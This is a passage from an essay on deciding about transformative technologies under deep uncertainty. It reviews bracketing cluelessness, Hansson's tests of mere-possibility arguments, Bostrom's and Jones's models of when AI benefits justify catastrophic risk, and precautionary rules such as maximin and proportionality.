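*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule under which known benefits would often decide the matter. It starts from the intuition that people should act on the consequences they are not clueless about and "bracket", or set aside, the rest.

The paper's example is a choice between buying bednets and granting wishes to sick children. The nets are worth 10 units to one child, and a wish is worth 1 unit to another. Future generations lose 100 units if resources run out and gain 50 if they do not. The probability that resources run out is 30 percent if the money goes to wishes, and the paper lets it range from 30 to 80 percent if the money goes to nets. This is a mistake, because the nets could then never be better than wishes for future generations, and by the paper's own definitions future generations would count against the nets. A range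 of 20 to 80 percent gives the intended case. The expected total for nets then lies between −60 and +30, compared with +6 for wishes, so nobody can say which is better overall. If future generations are set aside, the nets are better, by 10 units to 1.

Applied to technology, bracketing would support half of the third premise. It would let a decision-maker leave out U without claiming that U is zero or that the world will be better off. Kollin and colleagues say one can read their rule as an account of which option to choose, not of which is better.

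The simplest form of the rule, "bottom-up" bracketing, removes every person for whom the comparison is unclear. This can lead to a choice that is worse whatever happens. Suppose option A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Ben or Cara, but nobody knows which. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under A. B always yields 20 units in total, and A always yields 11. But the comparison is unclear for Ben and for Cara taken separately, so the rule removes both and chooses A because A is better for Ann. *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, a defence of this version, accepts that drawback because it treats each person's prospects as what matters morally.

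Kollin and colleagues prefer a "top-down" version, which starts with the largest groups of people for whom the comparison is clear and selects an option if the comparisons for all those groups favor it. Ann, Ben and Cara together are such a group, so this version selects B.

Both versions can rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison sets different people aside. Someone who made a series of trades based on such a ranking could end up with something worse than they started with. Kollin and colleagues reply that people should first remove any plan that would at some stage require a clearly worse choice, then apply the rule to the whole plans that remain. They admit that their version may not always recommend gathering information that would end the cluelessness. This is a serious gap in a rule for developing technology, since testing can often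 provide such information.

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts the basic idea. He thinks the reasons that concern a person do not disappear just because nobody can tell which way they point, and that they may still outweigh the clear reasons on the other side. Kollin and colleagues reply that this assumes the view of reasons they reject. They defend bracketing largely because it gives sensible answers in examples like the bednets. That is weaker support for using it on a transformative technology, where people have had little chance to test their intuitions.

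It is also unclear how many effects would remain to guide a decision after bracketing. In an online discussion of the proposal, also titled *Bracketing Cluelessness*, one commenter notes that people may be clueless about near effects too when the mechanisms are complex or unfamiliar. Suppose that a technology brings people alive today 10 units of benefit but might also kill them, at a loss of 1,000 units, with a probability anywhere from zero to 2 percent. Their expected net benefit then ranges from −10 to +10 units. Bracketing no longer settles the choice, because it is unclear whether the technology would be better in expectation even for the people who were supposed to benefit.

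### Arguments from what might happen

People often argue that a technology should be stopped because it could lead to a terrible result, or developed because it could lead to a wonderful one, without mentioning how probable that result is. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls these mere-possibility arguments. The argument from unknown harm often takes this form.

The mere possibility of harm can justify stopping. Hansson imagines a visitor to an arms factory who picks up a newly made pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. "It can be loaded" is a good enough reason to stop, even if there is no reason to think that it is loaded, since he gives up nothing of value by stopping. Hansson contrasts this with research on tiny devices that carry drugs to a diseased organ. The devices might prove toxic after years of use, but they might also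 cure diseases better than existing treatments, so stopping the research could be a serious loss.

Mere possibilities are endless. Almost any act, for example, might cause a quarrel that leads to a war. Hansson proposes two tests to find the possibilities that deserve attention.

Hansson's test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite possibility that is at least as plausible and important as the original one. Critics of nanotechnology feared implants that control a person's behaviour, but similar implants might restore movement to disabled people. Others feared that insect-sized flying robots would be used as weapons, but the same robots could be used for spying, and better intelligence might make war less likely. A critic could reply that terrorists might use the robots, and a defender could answer that the robots would help to find terrorists. Hansson leaves this dispute open.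 He also notes that if the two possibilities are equally important, the opposite one defeats the argument for stopping but does not show that anyone should go ahead.

A predicted effect fails the test of alternative causes if it is just as plausible without the technology. Hansson thinks the fear of a "nano divide" between rich and poor fails because almost any useful technology could create one. The hope that nanotechnology will make it cheap to remove salt from seawater also fails unless somebody can outline how, since biotechnology or something else might do it first.

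These tests are more demanding than a general claim that unknown effects cancel, because someone has to name the opposite possibility and argue that it is plausible. They can remove vague hopes and fears from a debate. But in the virus example, the vaccine and the weapon both depend on the research, and neither is obviously less plausible or important than the other, so people still have to weigh them.

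By 2011, Hansson had made the tests part of a five-step procedure. People first look for possibilities that point in different directions, and scientists then try to refute them or make them more specific. Physicists did this with the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would destroy the Earth. They pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without destroying it. The two tests come next, and people then judge how serious the remaining possibilities are, paying attention to effects that are new, have no clear limits in space or time, or disturb complex systems.

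The last step is hypothetical retrospection. Decision-makers imagine several possible futures for each option, look back from each one, and ask whether the choice was defensible given what they knew when they made it. A factory owner who installs a fire alarm can defend the expense even if there is never a fire, and an owner who saves the money may still have chosen poorly even if there is never a fire. The aim is to find an option that people could defend in every future they have considered.

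Suppose the technology in the worked example does 150 units of net harm. "We expected a gain of 10" would be a poor defence from developers who had never looked for reasons why the mean of U might be negative, or who had left out a cheap safeguard. It would be a better defence if they had looked for such reasons and included the safeguard. However, the method may not settle whether to build the technology, because people harmed by it could ask why it was built, and patients it would have cured could ask why it was not.

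### When extinction is possible

Extinction is the hardest case for the claim that unknown effects cancel. It would remove everything of value that could have followed, and few benefits seem large enough to balance it. If developing a technology could cause extinction and refraining could not, the risk would have no counterpart to cancel it, and the expected value of the unknown effects could be far below zero.

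The usual reply is that holding back can be catastrophic as well. Humanity already faces pandemics, asteroids and nuclear weapons, and a new technology may prevent a disaster that would otherwise happen. Permanent stagnation could also count as an existential catastrophe, even though humanity would survive it. Let V be the value of humanity's future, c the probability that the technology causes extinction, and s the probability that it prevents an extinction that would otherwise occur. These two possibilities contribute roughly

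(s − c) × V

to the expected net effect. If V is 100,000 units, a known benefit of 10 disappears once c exceeds s by one in 10,000. If s exceeds c by the same amount, the benefit doubles. Nobody can estimate either probability so finely for a technology that does not exist yet. The possibility of extinction therefore does not show that the expected net effect is negative, but it can make the doubt about U so large that ordinary benefits no longer matter. Some economists have put numbers on this trade-off for AI. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, does not separate the options if extinction is the worst outcome of both.

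Hansson's tests can show whether the two sides are alike in a particular case. A spacecraft that could push an asteroid off course offers a specific kind of protection. The claim that nanotechnology might save humanity from something is like the hope for cheap fresh water, since another technology might achieve the same thing. A general appeal to unknown protective uses also doesn't answer a specific fear, such as Joy's fear of runaway self-replication. The appeal to stagnation is weak for a similar reason, because giving up one technology need not end progress. People who hold back can often change their minds later, although a disaster that the technology would have prevented may come first.

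Protective technologies can also do harm. Kollin and colleagues cite the philosopher Simon Friederich, who argues that research meant to prevent pandemics may help someone make a biological weapon, and that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. They conclude that people are often clueless about whether an attempt to prevent extinction will work.

Greaves and William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher, resist that conclusion. In a 2021 paper they doubted that any reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to undermine the case for improving the far future. For instance, they did not think such a set would include the view that work on reducing the risks of AI saves only 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues call this confidence unjustified, because the causal routes are complex and some have not been thought of. The two sides have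 no agreed method for deciding how wide the set should be. Even if Greaves and MacAskill are right, their claim is about efforts to make the future safer, and the developer of a powerful new technology would still have to show that developing it is such an effort.

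## Models in which the benefits of a technology justify accepting catastrophic risk

Unless medicine improves enormously, nearly everyone now alive will almost certainly die within a hundred years. Developers who believe that their technology would bring the necessary medicine can therefore respond to fears of extinction by arguing that if they stop, the same people will still die, though later and at different times.

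*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) gives the strongest quantified argument for accepting catastrophic risk to gain a technology's benefits. The technology is superintelligence, or AI that far exceeds people in nearly every field. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that did what people wanted would cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building one to a risky heart operation on a patient who will die without it, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics do.

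The result depends on whose interests count. A person-affecting view counts effects on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. If humanity went extinct tomorrow, the average living person would lose about forty years of life, which is a loss on both views. The loss of everyone who would have been born later counts only on the impersonal view. Bostrom takes the person-affecting view in this paper and leaves the impersonal one for future work.

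### The go/no-go model

The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, so Bostrom rounds the average remaining life to 40 years. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's risk of dying falls to that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. Let x be the probability of failure. Launching raises life expectancy if

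(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

In other words, a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people already expect. The general condition is

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. If success added only 20 years of life, the threshold would be 33 percent. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 67 percent.

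Only the 40 years in this calculation can be predicted. The 1,400 years depend on a forecast that superintelligence will find treatments for ageing and that people everywhere will receive them. If a successful launch had only a 10 percent chance of achieving this and otherwise left life expectancy unchanged, the average after success would be 176 years and the threshold 77 percent. With a 1 percent chance, the threshold would be 25 percent. Bostrom calls 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or make even longer lives possible. These possibilities are reasons to raise the figure for complete success, but they do not make that success certain.

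### Waiting for a safer launch

People can also launch later, after more research on safety. Bostrom's next model assumes that this research cuts the risk by a fixed percentage each year. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls. The expected remaining life with a launch after t years is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term is the life that people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 percent of people die before they can benefit. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to

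p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The formula gives these delays:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk at which to launch (p*) | Delay if risk is now 20% | Delay if risk is now 50% | Delay if risk is now 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31 years |
| 5% | 32% | None | 9 years | 21 years |
| 20% | 10% | 3 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1 year | 2 years | 2 years |

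The best launch date is latest when safety research moves at a moderate pace or the risk starts very high. If the research is very slow, waiting achieves little, and if it is very fast, the work is soon done. Bostrom emphasizes that most of the delays are short, but the risk that remains at the best launch date can be large. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls each year by a twentieth of its current level, people who want to live as long as possible should wait nine years and then accept a 32 percent chance that everyone dies.

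Bostrom then changes how the model values years of life. The table below applies his formulas to the same example, a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Added assumption | Threshold if the choice is now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 97% | 9 years | 32% |
| Later years count for less (3% a year) | 44% | 15 years | 23% |
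| Life after success is twice as good | 72% | 6 years | 37% |
| Extra years have diminishing value | 61% | 9 years | 31% |

Discounting reduces the value of the centuries that success would bring by much more than it reduces the value of the next few decades. At 3 percent a year, an average of 1,400 years counts as about 33 and an average of 40 years as about 18, which cuts the threshold for acceptable risk by more than half. A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner, but in this example even an infinitely good life would not justify launching immediately if the risk were above 52 percent, because waiting would still improve the chance of reaching that life. If life after the launch would be sufficiently better, discounting becomes a reason to launch sooner, because impatient people want the better life to start.

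The last row reflects most people's unwillingness to accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Bostrom draws on studies in health economics and assumes that the value of a life rises with its length to the power 0.74. Someone with this preference would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death for a 60 percent chance of doubling their remaining life. Many people would probably refuse that too, so the adjustment may be too small.

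### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

In the models described so far, safety research makes steady progress and the technology is ready to launch. Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before anyone has built AGI from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. Researchers can study only AGI's predecessors until it exists. They can then test the real system, look for ways it fails and use it to help with safety research. He expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months after AGI is built, fast progress for about another year, and then a slowdown as researchers run out of easier problems.

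His advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", follows from this pattern. He recommends that developers reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before full deployment, when an extra month of work improves safety most. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In some of these, it is also best to speed up the earlier stage so that researchers can start working on the real system sooner. A pause would also let people act on safety test results instead of fixing a date in advance.

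This advice depends on an assumed pattern of progress that nobody has measured for a superintelligence. It also requires the developer to stop when the finished system is most valuable. Bostrom thinks a leading developer could use its lead over competitors to pause, but notes that such leads are currently a few months. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but he lists many ways it might go wrong. For example, the work might move to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He therefore says that his models do not support any particular policy on their own.

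If medicine improved without superintelligence, it would be best to wait longer before developing superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI with the same risk of death they now face in less than ten. Critics complained that the paper treats this scenario as a variation instead of estimating how likely it is. Their complaint is reasonable, because the surgery comparison is much weaker if the patient has another treatment.

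The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier launch, so a policy that gives priority to the worst-off would also favour launching earlier. If a life is complete at about seventy, a later launch is better, because an early one mainly endangers the young. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is complete at that age, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life to spend the rest of that year in excellent health.

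### Growth against extinction

The usual economic argument for a new technology is that it makes people richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that preceded the journal article *The AI Dilemma* (2024), asks how much risk of extinction greater wealth could justify. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines that society runs an advanced AI for T years. Consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the AI may cause extinction at a rate δ:

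consumption after T years = c₀e^(gT)

chance of surviving T years = e^(−δT)

The best choice is to keep running the AI as long as

v(c) < g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption at about $40,000 a year, so v(c) is now about 6. He assumes growth of 10 percent and a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, which makes g/δ equal to 10. As people become richer, each year of life is worth more to them, and they should stop when v(c) reaches 10.

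When society should stop depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With today's consumption set to 1, v(c) = 6 + log c, so consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v(c) to reach 10. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit. Then v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57 percent. Society should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent risk of extinction.

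In a second model, all of the risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. These are the highest risks worth accepting:

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
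| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because well-being has an upper limit. Halving the death rate justifies a much larger one. It gives people more years of life, which is also what extinction would take from them, so the gain does not shrink as the gain from extra consumption does. The curvature in Bostrom's model applies to extra years of life, so his value of 0.26 is not directly comparable to Jones's γ. But both models support taking large risks mainly when AI makes people live much longer, and far less when it only makes them richer.

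### Counting people who do not exist yet

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) concluded that safety matters far more than speed on the impersonal view. He estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies contains about 10¹³ stars and that about 10¹⁰ people could live around each one, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

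The 2003 paper already argued that people who hold a person-affecting view should put more weight on speed, because they must balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that living people die of old age before the technology arrives. So the 2026 paper is less of a reversal than it may seem.

The example with a starting risk of 50 percent shows how much this matters. On an impersonal view, the main danger of waiting is that something else destroys humanity first. Let h be the yearly probability of that, and ignore the other costs of delay. Waiting is then worthwhile until the risk from AI has fallen to

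h/(h + r)

If h is 0.1 percent, this is about 2 percent, and the best delay is 64 years instead of nine. If h is 1 percent, the best delay falls to 22 years. An impersonal view therefore favours a long wait only if humanity is fairly safe in the meantime.

Jones also counts future people, but his results can support taking much larger risks. In his model with infinite consumption and γ equal to 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if AI does not affect mortality. If AI halves the death rate, the same change raises it from 30 to 91 percent. Longer lives benefit every later generation and make the population larger. In a simpler example, doubling everyone's lifespan while births stay constant doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 percent risk of extinction to achieve it.

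Jones's conclusion differs from that of *Astronomical Waste* mainly because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people refuse it in that comparison, future generations lose the longer lives forever. If people can adopt it later, they lose only the benefits of the years in between, and Bostrom's argument for safety applies again. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while investment in safety lowers the risk. Houlden (2024) looked at such pauses in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, an extension of the model. A correction in August 2025 reported that the original code had missed some of the best solutions and new code had found cases in which a pause was optimal.

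### Distribution, preferences and consent

A footnote in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets x stand for the expected share of people who die, instead of the chance that everyone dies. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic used this to compare two launches. The first has a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and otherwise gives everyone 1,400 years of life. The second is certain to kill 97 percent of people and gives the survivors 1,400 years. The two are equal in the go/no-go model. Most people would find the second launch monstrous, but the first seems worse to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because it would probably leave no one to have children.

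Bostrom replied that the model shows only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. He also said that killing randomly chosen people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even if the expected results are the same. The critic answered that the more elaborate models have a similar problem, since under some of them launching is also preferable at a high risk, such as 32 percent. Jones sees a related limitation in his own model, which treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction. He says many people would consider extinction worse and accept less risk.

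The mathematician Olle Häggström is troubled by the decision to count only existing people and focus on their well-being. In *Full speed ahead!*, he points out that existing people also have preferences about what happens after they die. He cares about future generations himself, and the models leave this out. Bostrom does consider people who care about others, but only about others who are alive. He argues that old people who want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake roughly balance young people who want an earlier one for their parents and grandparents. This does not answer Häggström's objection, because nothing similar offsets concern for people not yet born.

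Even a modest concern for later generations would change the results. Suppose people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for their sake, as the critic who made the 97 percent comparison also proposed. In the example where all years have equal value, people could then wait 22 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would fall from 32 to 16 percent.

In the online discussion, Bostrom said that he considers the person-affecting view only one part of a sensible overall view, but thinks it is useful to work out its implications separately. He added that governments usually act on a narrower view, since they care little about people in other countries, let alone people in the distant future. Critics replied that governments plan for nuclear waste and climate change over decades or centuries, and that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to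 extinction. Bostrom's description of ordinary politics is probably fair, but a government's neglect of future generations does not justify risking that they will never exist.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for speed while being able to fall back on the more modest claim that the paper only explores one moral view. Bostrom states the paper's limits openly, including in the subtitle, which refers to "existing people". However, the comparison with surgery and the advice about harbours are much easier to remember than these limits.

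Häggström's strongest objection is about consent, which he says the paper never mentions. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even if the operation would probably extend the patient's life. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He does not ask for unanimous agreement, which would amount to a ban. A defender of rapid development could reply that people who are dying have not consented to a ban either. Their lack of consent is a reason to include them in the decision, but it does not entitle a developer to decide for them.

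The models also assume that a successful launch benefits everyone. Bostrom sets aside the question of which countries or companies would gain most. Some critics feared that a few powerful people would control the technology and use it to dominate everyone else, perhaps permanently. The go/no-go model cannot represent this fear because it has no outcome worse than immediate death. Any significant chance of an outcome worse than death would lower the threshold.

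### The probabilities that the models require

Using these models requires numbers for quantities that are deeply uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports several estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. These estimates are worded differently, and none is based on a record of similar events.

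A very high threshold would largely avoid this problem. If launching were worthwhile at any risk below 97 percent, nearly everyone's estimate would be low enough, and nobody would need to know the exact risk. Even someone otherwise clueless about the total effects could then decide based on the known benefits. But the threshold is uncertain too. In Jones's second model with γ equal to 2, a risk of 20 percent is far too high if AI brings only faster growth, but low enough if it also halves the death rate. His first model is just as sensitive. If γ is 1, doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best choice from running the AI for 40 years to not running it at all. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up" and presents his models as a way to understand the trade-off, without claiming that they settle it.

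Bostrom responds to the uncertainty by calculating results for many starting risks and rates of progress. His model of safety testing treats the starting risk as unknown and assigns equal probability to 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. This again applies the principle of indifference, so the result depends on which values are listed. These seven values average 50 percent. Replacing the three highest with 2, 3 and 10 percent would reduce the average to 13 percent, and no evidence about superintelligence favours one list over the other.

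## Precautionary rules and the case for holding back

Precautionary rules call for protection before anyone has proved harm. They offer a way to decide without the probabilities of catastrophe that the models of Bostrom and Jones require. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes part of the rules' appeal to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link to lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

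### Harm, evidence and response

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher Daniel Steel divides a precautionary rule into three parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what people should then do. Two precautionary rules can differ on all three.

The Rio wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, from the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American advocacy group, came out of a 1998 meeting of about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) explained how the Commission, the European Union's executive, intended to use the principle.

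| | Harm | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations (Rio) | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Can fall short of full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| SEHN (Wingspread) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Some causes and effects may remain unproven | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on the activity's proponent |
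| European Commission | Effects that may breach the level of protection the Union has chosen | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation | Anything from research to a ban, in proportion and open to review |

The Rio wording rules out only one excuse for delay, so a government can still do nothing if the available measures cost too much. The Wingspread wording is much more demanding because any threat of harm requires action. But it does not specify which measures to take, so a warning label might satisfy it as well as a ban would.

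The European Commission gave the most detail. It said regulators should listen to credible scientists even when they are in the minority, and should keep a measure in place while the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept, but should not aim for zero risk. It also said a total ban may be disproportionate in some cases and the only possible response in others. European law already puts the burden of proof on companies that sell drugs, pesticides and food additives, but the Commission refused to make this a general rule.

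All three texts concern health and the environment. They would not cover a technology that harmed neither but concentrated power in a few hands, so applying them to a transformative technology means extending them.

The evidence threshold matters because regulators can err by restricting something harmless or by allowing something dangerous. Scientists usually guard against false alarms, since a false claim can mislead later research. Defenders of precaution think regulators should worry more about missed dangers. Toxicologists do this by taking a dose that seems acceptable in animals and dividing it, usually by 100, to get a limit for people. Nobody can set a safety margin for superintelligence this way, because there is no equivalent of the animal experiment.

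### Maximin

Many philosophers have tried to turn the precautionary principle into an exact rule, and the usual candidate is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that a technology will turn out to be either safe or dangerous, with these results:

| | If it is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Develop it | +100 | −1,000 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 |

The worst result of developing the technology is −1,000 and the worst result of holding back is 0, so maximin recommends holding back. It would do so even if the possible gain were a million units or the danger had a one-in-a-billion probability. But maximin has no built-in bias against technology. If holding back could lead to an epidemic with a value of −1,001 that the technology would have prevented, maximin recommends development.

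Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6 units with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, whose worst outcome is better (6 units rather than 5). Yet someone who was 99 percent sure of the scenario with the higher payoffs would expect 6.99 units from the first option and 14.9 from the second.

A milder rule, the Hurwicz criterion, gives a weight α to the worst outcome of each option and the remaining weight to the best. In the table, developing the technology is then preferable only if

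100 × (1 − α) − 1,000 × α > 0

α < 1/11 ≈ 9%

Someone who gives the worst outcome a weight of 10 percent would therefore still hold back. Research on the technology could not show that this weight was wrong, because it expresses the person's caution rather than a probability.

Cautious people can also disagree about what to avoid. In an example from Hansson, a lake is dying, and adding a chemical might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17, compared with −12 for doing nothing, so maximin recommends doing nothing. Minimax regret, a rival rule, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical could fall short of that by at most 5, and doing nothing by at most 7,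 so this rule recommends adding it. Hansson thinks that only maximin deserves to be called precautionary. Other writers prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by holding back.

### Gardiner's conditions

Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works on climate change, defended a restricted use of maximin in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He adapted conditions from the political philosopher John Rawls and argued that maximin is reasonable when all of them hold:

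- people have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes
- they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees
- the options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic

Transformative technologies usually meet the condition about probabilities, at least for their long-run effects.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet, and whether it is met depends on what the technology offers and to whom. Under some of Jones's results, even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk of extinction, so people who are already rich come fairly close to meeting the condition if the technology would only make them richer, but a patient whose disease it might cure does not. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads the condition as a claim that some losses are so bad that no gain could make up for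 them, though the patient could say this about their own death.

Extinction is clearly unacceptable, but holding back must also guarantee a minimum that people can accept. It cannot do this if humanity faces other threats that only the technology would remove. Permanent poverty would also be an unacceptable minimum for those who have to live in it.

Deciding whether an outcome is realistic is difficult when nobody can give its probability. David Resnik, a bioethicist, suggests asking whether there are good scientific arguments for it, such as a known mechanism or a precedent. By this standard, the escape of an engineered virus is a realistic outcome, because viruses spread and have escaped from laboratories before, but the destruction of humanity by a technology in some way that nobody can describe is not.

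Gardiner's rule therefore gives the clearest advice when a technology has a known route to catastrophe and benefits that people could easily do without. For AI that might either cure ageing or kill everyone, its advice depends largely on how much people value longer lives, a question Bostrom also had to address in his models.

Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, considers Gardiner's rule redundant. He argues that wherever it applies, people would reach the same decision by giving every outcome an equal probability and maximizing expected value. In the table above, that gives −450 for developing the technology and 0 for holding back. Hansson calls this kind of reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy" because it treats the world as a casino with known odds. Bognar's method also relies on the principle of indifference, so its result depends on how the outcomes are divided. Splitting "safe" into twenty kinds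 of safety would make development look attractive, while holding back would still be the better choice under maximin.

*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes the claim in *A Core Precautionary Principle* that precaution has a core. It describes several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that together they match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does. It also denies that anyone can rank such practices from weak to strong. This is a good reason to be careful with the labels "weak" and "strong", but a decision about a new technology still needs some threshold, even if it differs from the one used in navigation.

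### Rules that forbid every option

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing. They require regulation of any activity that might threaten health, safety or the environment, but the regulation might threaten them too, so the principle may also forbid it. Banning a pesticide may allow disease to spread, and banning a power station may keep people dependent on a dirtier one. Weak versions avoid this problem, but Sunstein considered them trivial because everyone already agrees that action does not require absolute proof of harm.

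Sunstein's objection that precautionary rules are trivial is weaker than his objection that they are paralysing, because companies and governments have often cited a lack of proof as a reason not to act, as they did with asbestos. A rule that any possible harm can trigger is paralysing, but most versions set a higher threshold, and Sunstein favoured a narrower principle for catastrophes.

Steel replies by building a requirement of proportionality into the principle, with two parts, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that a version of the principle must not recommend against the same precaution it recommends. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the precautions that pass this test. People first decide which harm they want to prevent, then choose the lowest standard of evidence that still gives consistent advice.

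If a precautionary rule forbids any action that could conceivably lead to a pandemic killing many millions of people, it forbids research on dangerous viruses, because a virus could escape. It also forbids a ban on the research, because the ban could prevent a vaccine. A higher standard of evidence might require a credible account of how the action would lead to the pandemic. If there is such an account for the escape but not for the missing vaccine, a ban passes the test of consistency. If there is one for both, a ban fails, but stricter containment may pass because it reduces the danger of escape without ending the research.

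This procedure answers Sunstein's logical point but leaves much to judgement. People who raise the standard of evidence until the advice is consistent may set it too high for the evidence of a real danger to meet. They can also often choose a milder precaution instead of a higher standard, so two careful regulators could arrive at different policies.

There is also a moral reply to Sunstein, who treats the harms of acting and of refraining alike. The philosopher Stephen John argues that a government's duty not to harm its population outweighs its duty to do good. Simon Caney, a political theorist, adds that in climate policy the rich would receive nearly all the benefits of taking the risk, while many of those in danger are poor. Both arguments give defenders of precaution a reason to count the harms of acting more heavily, which the argument from unknown harm alone did not provide. They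 are strongest against a developer who endangers others for profit and weaker when a government bans other people from developing a cure, since the ban is also a government action.

The philosopher Martin Peterson made a more technical objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), where he proved that precise versions of the principle conflict with ordinary standards of rational choice. One version requires people to prefer the option with the lower chance of a fatal outcome, and to be indifferent if the chances are equal. Suppose two drugs each kill 1 percent of patients, but one cures 90 percent and the other cures 9 percent, and the remaining patients stay as they were. Under this rule the drugs are equally good, even though the first is clearly better.

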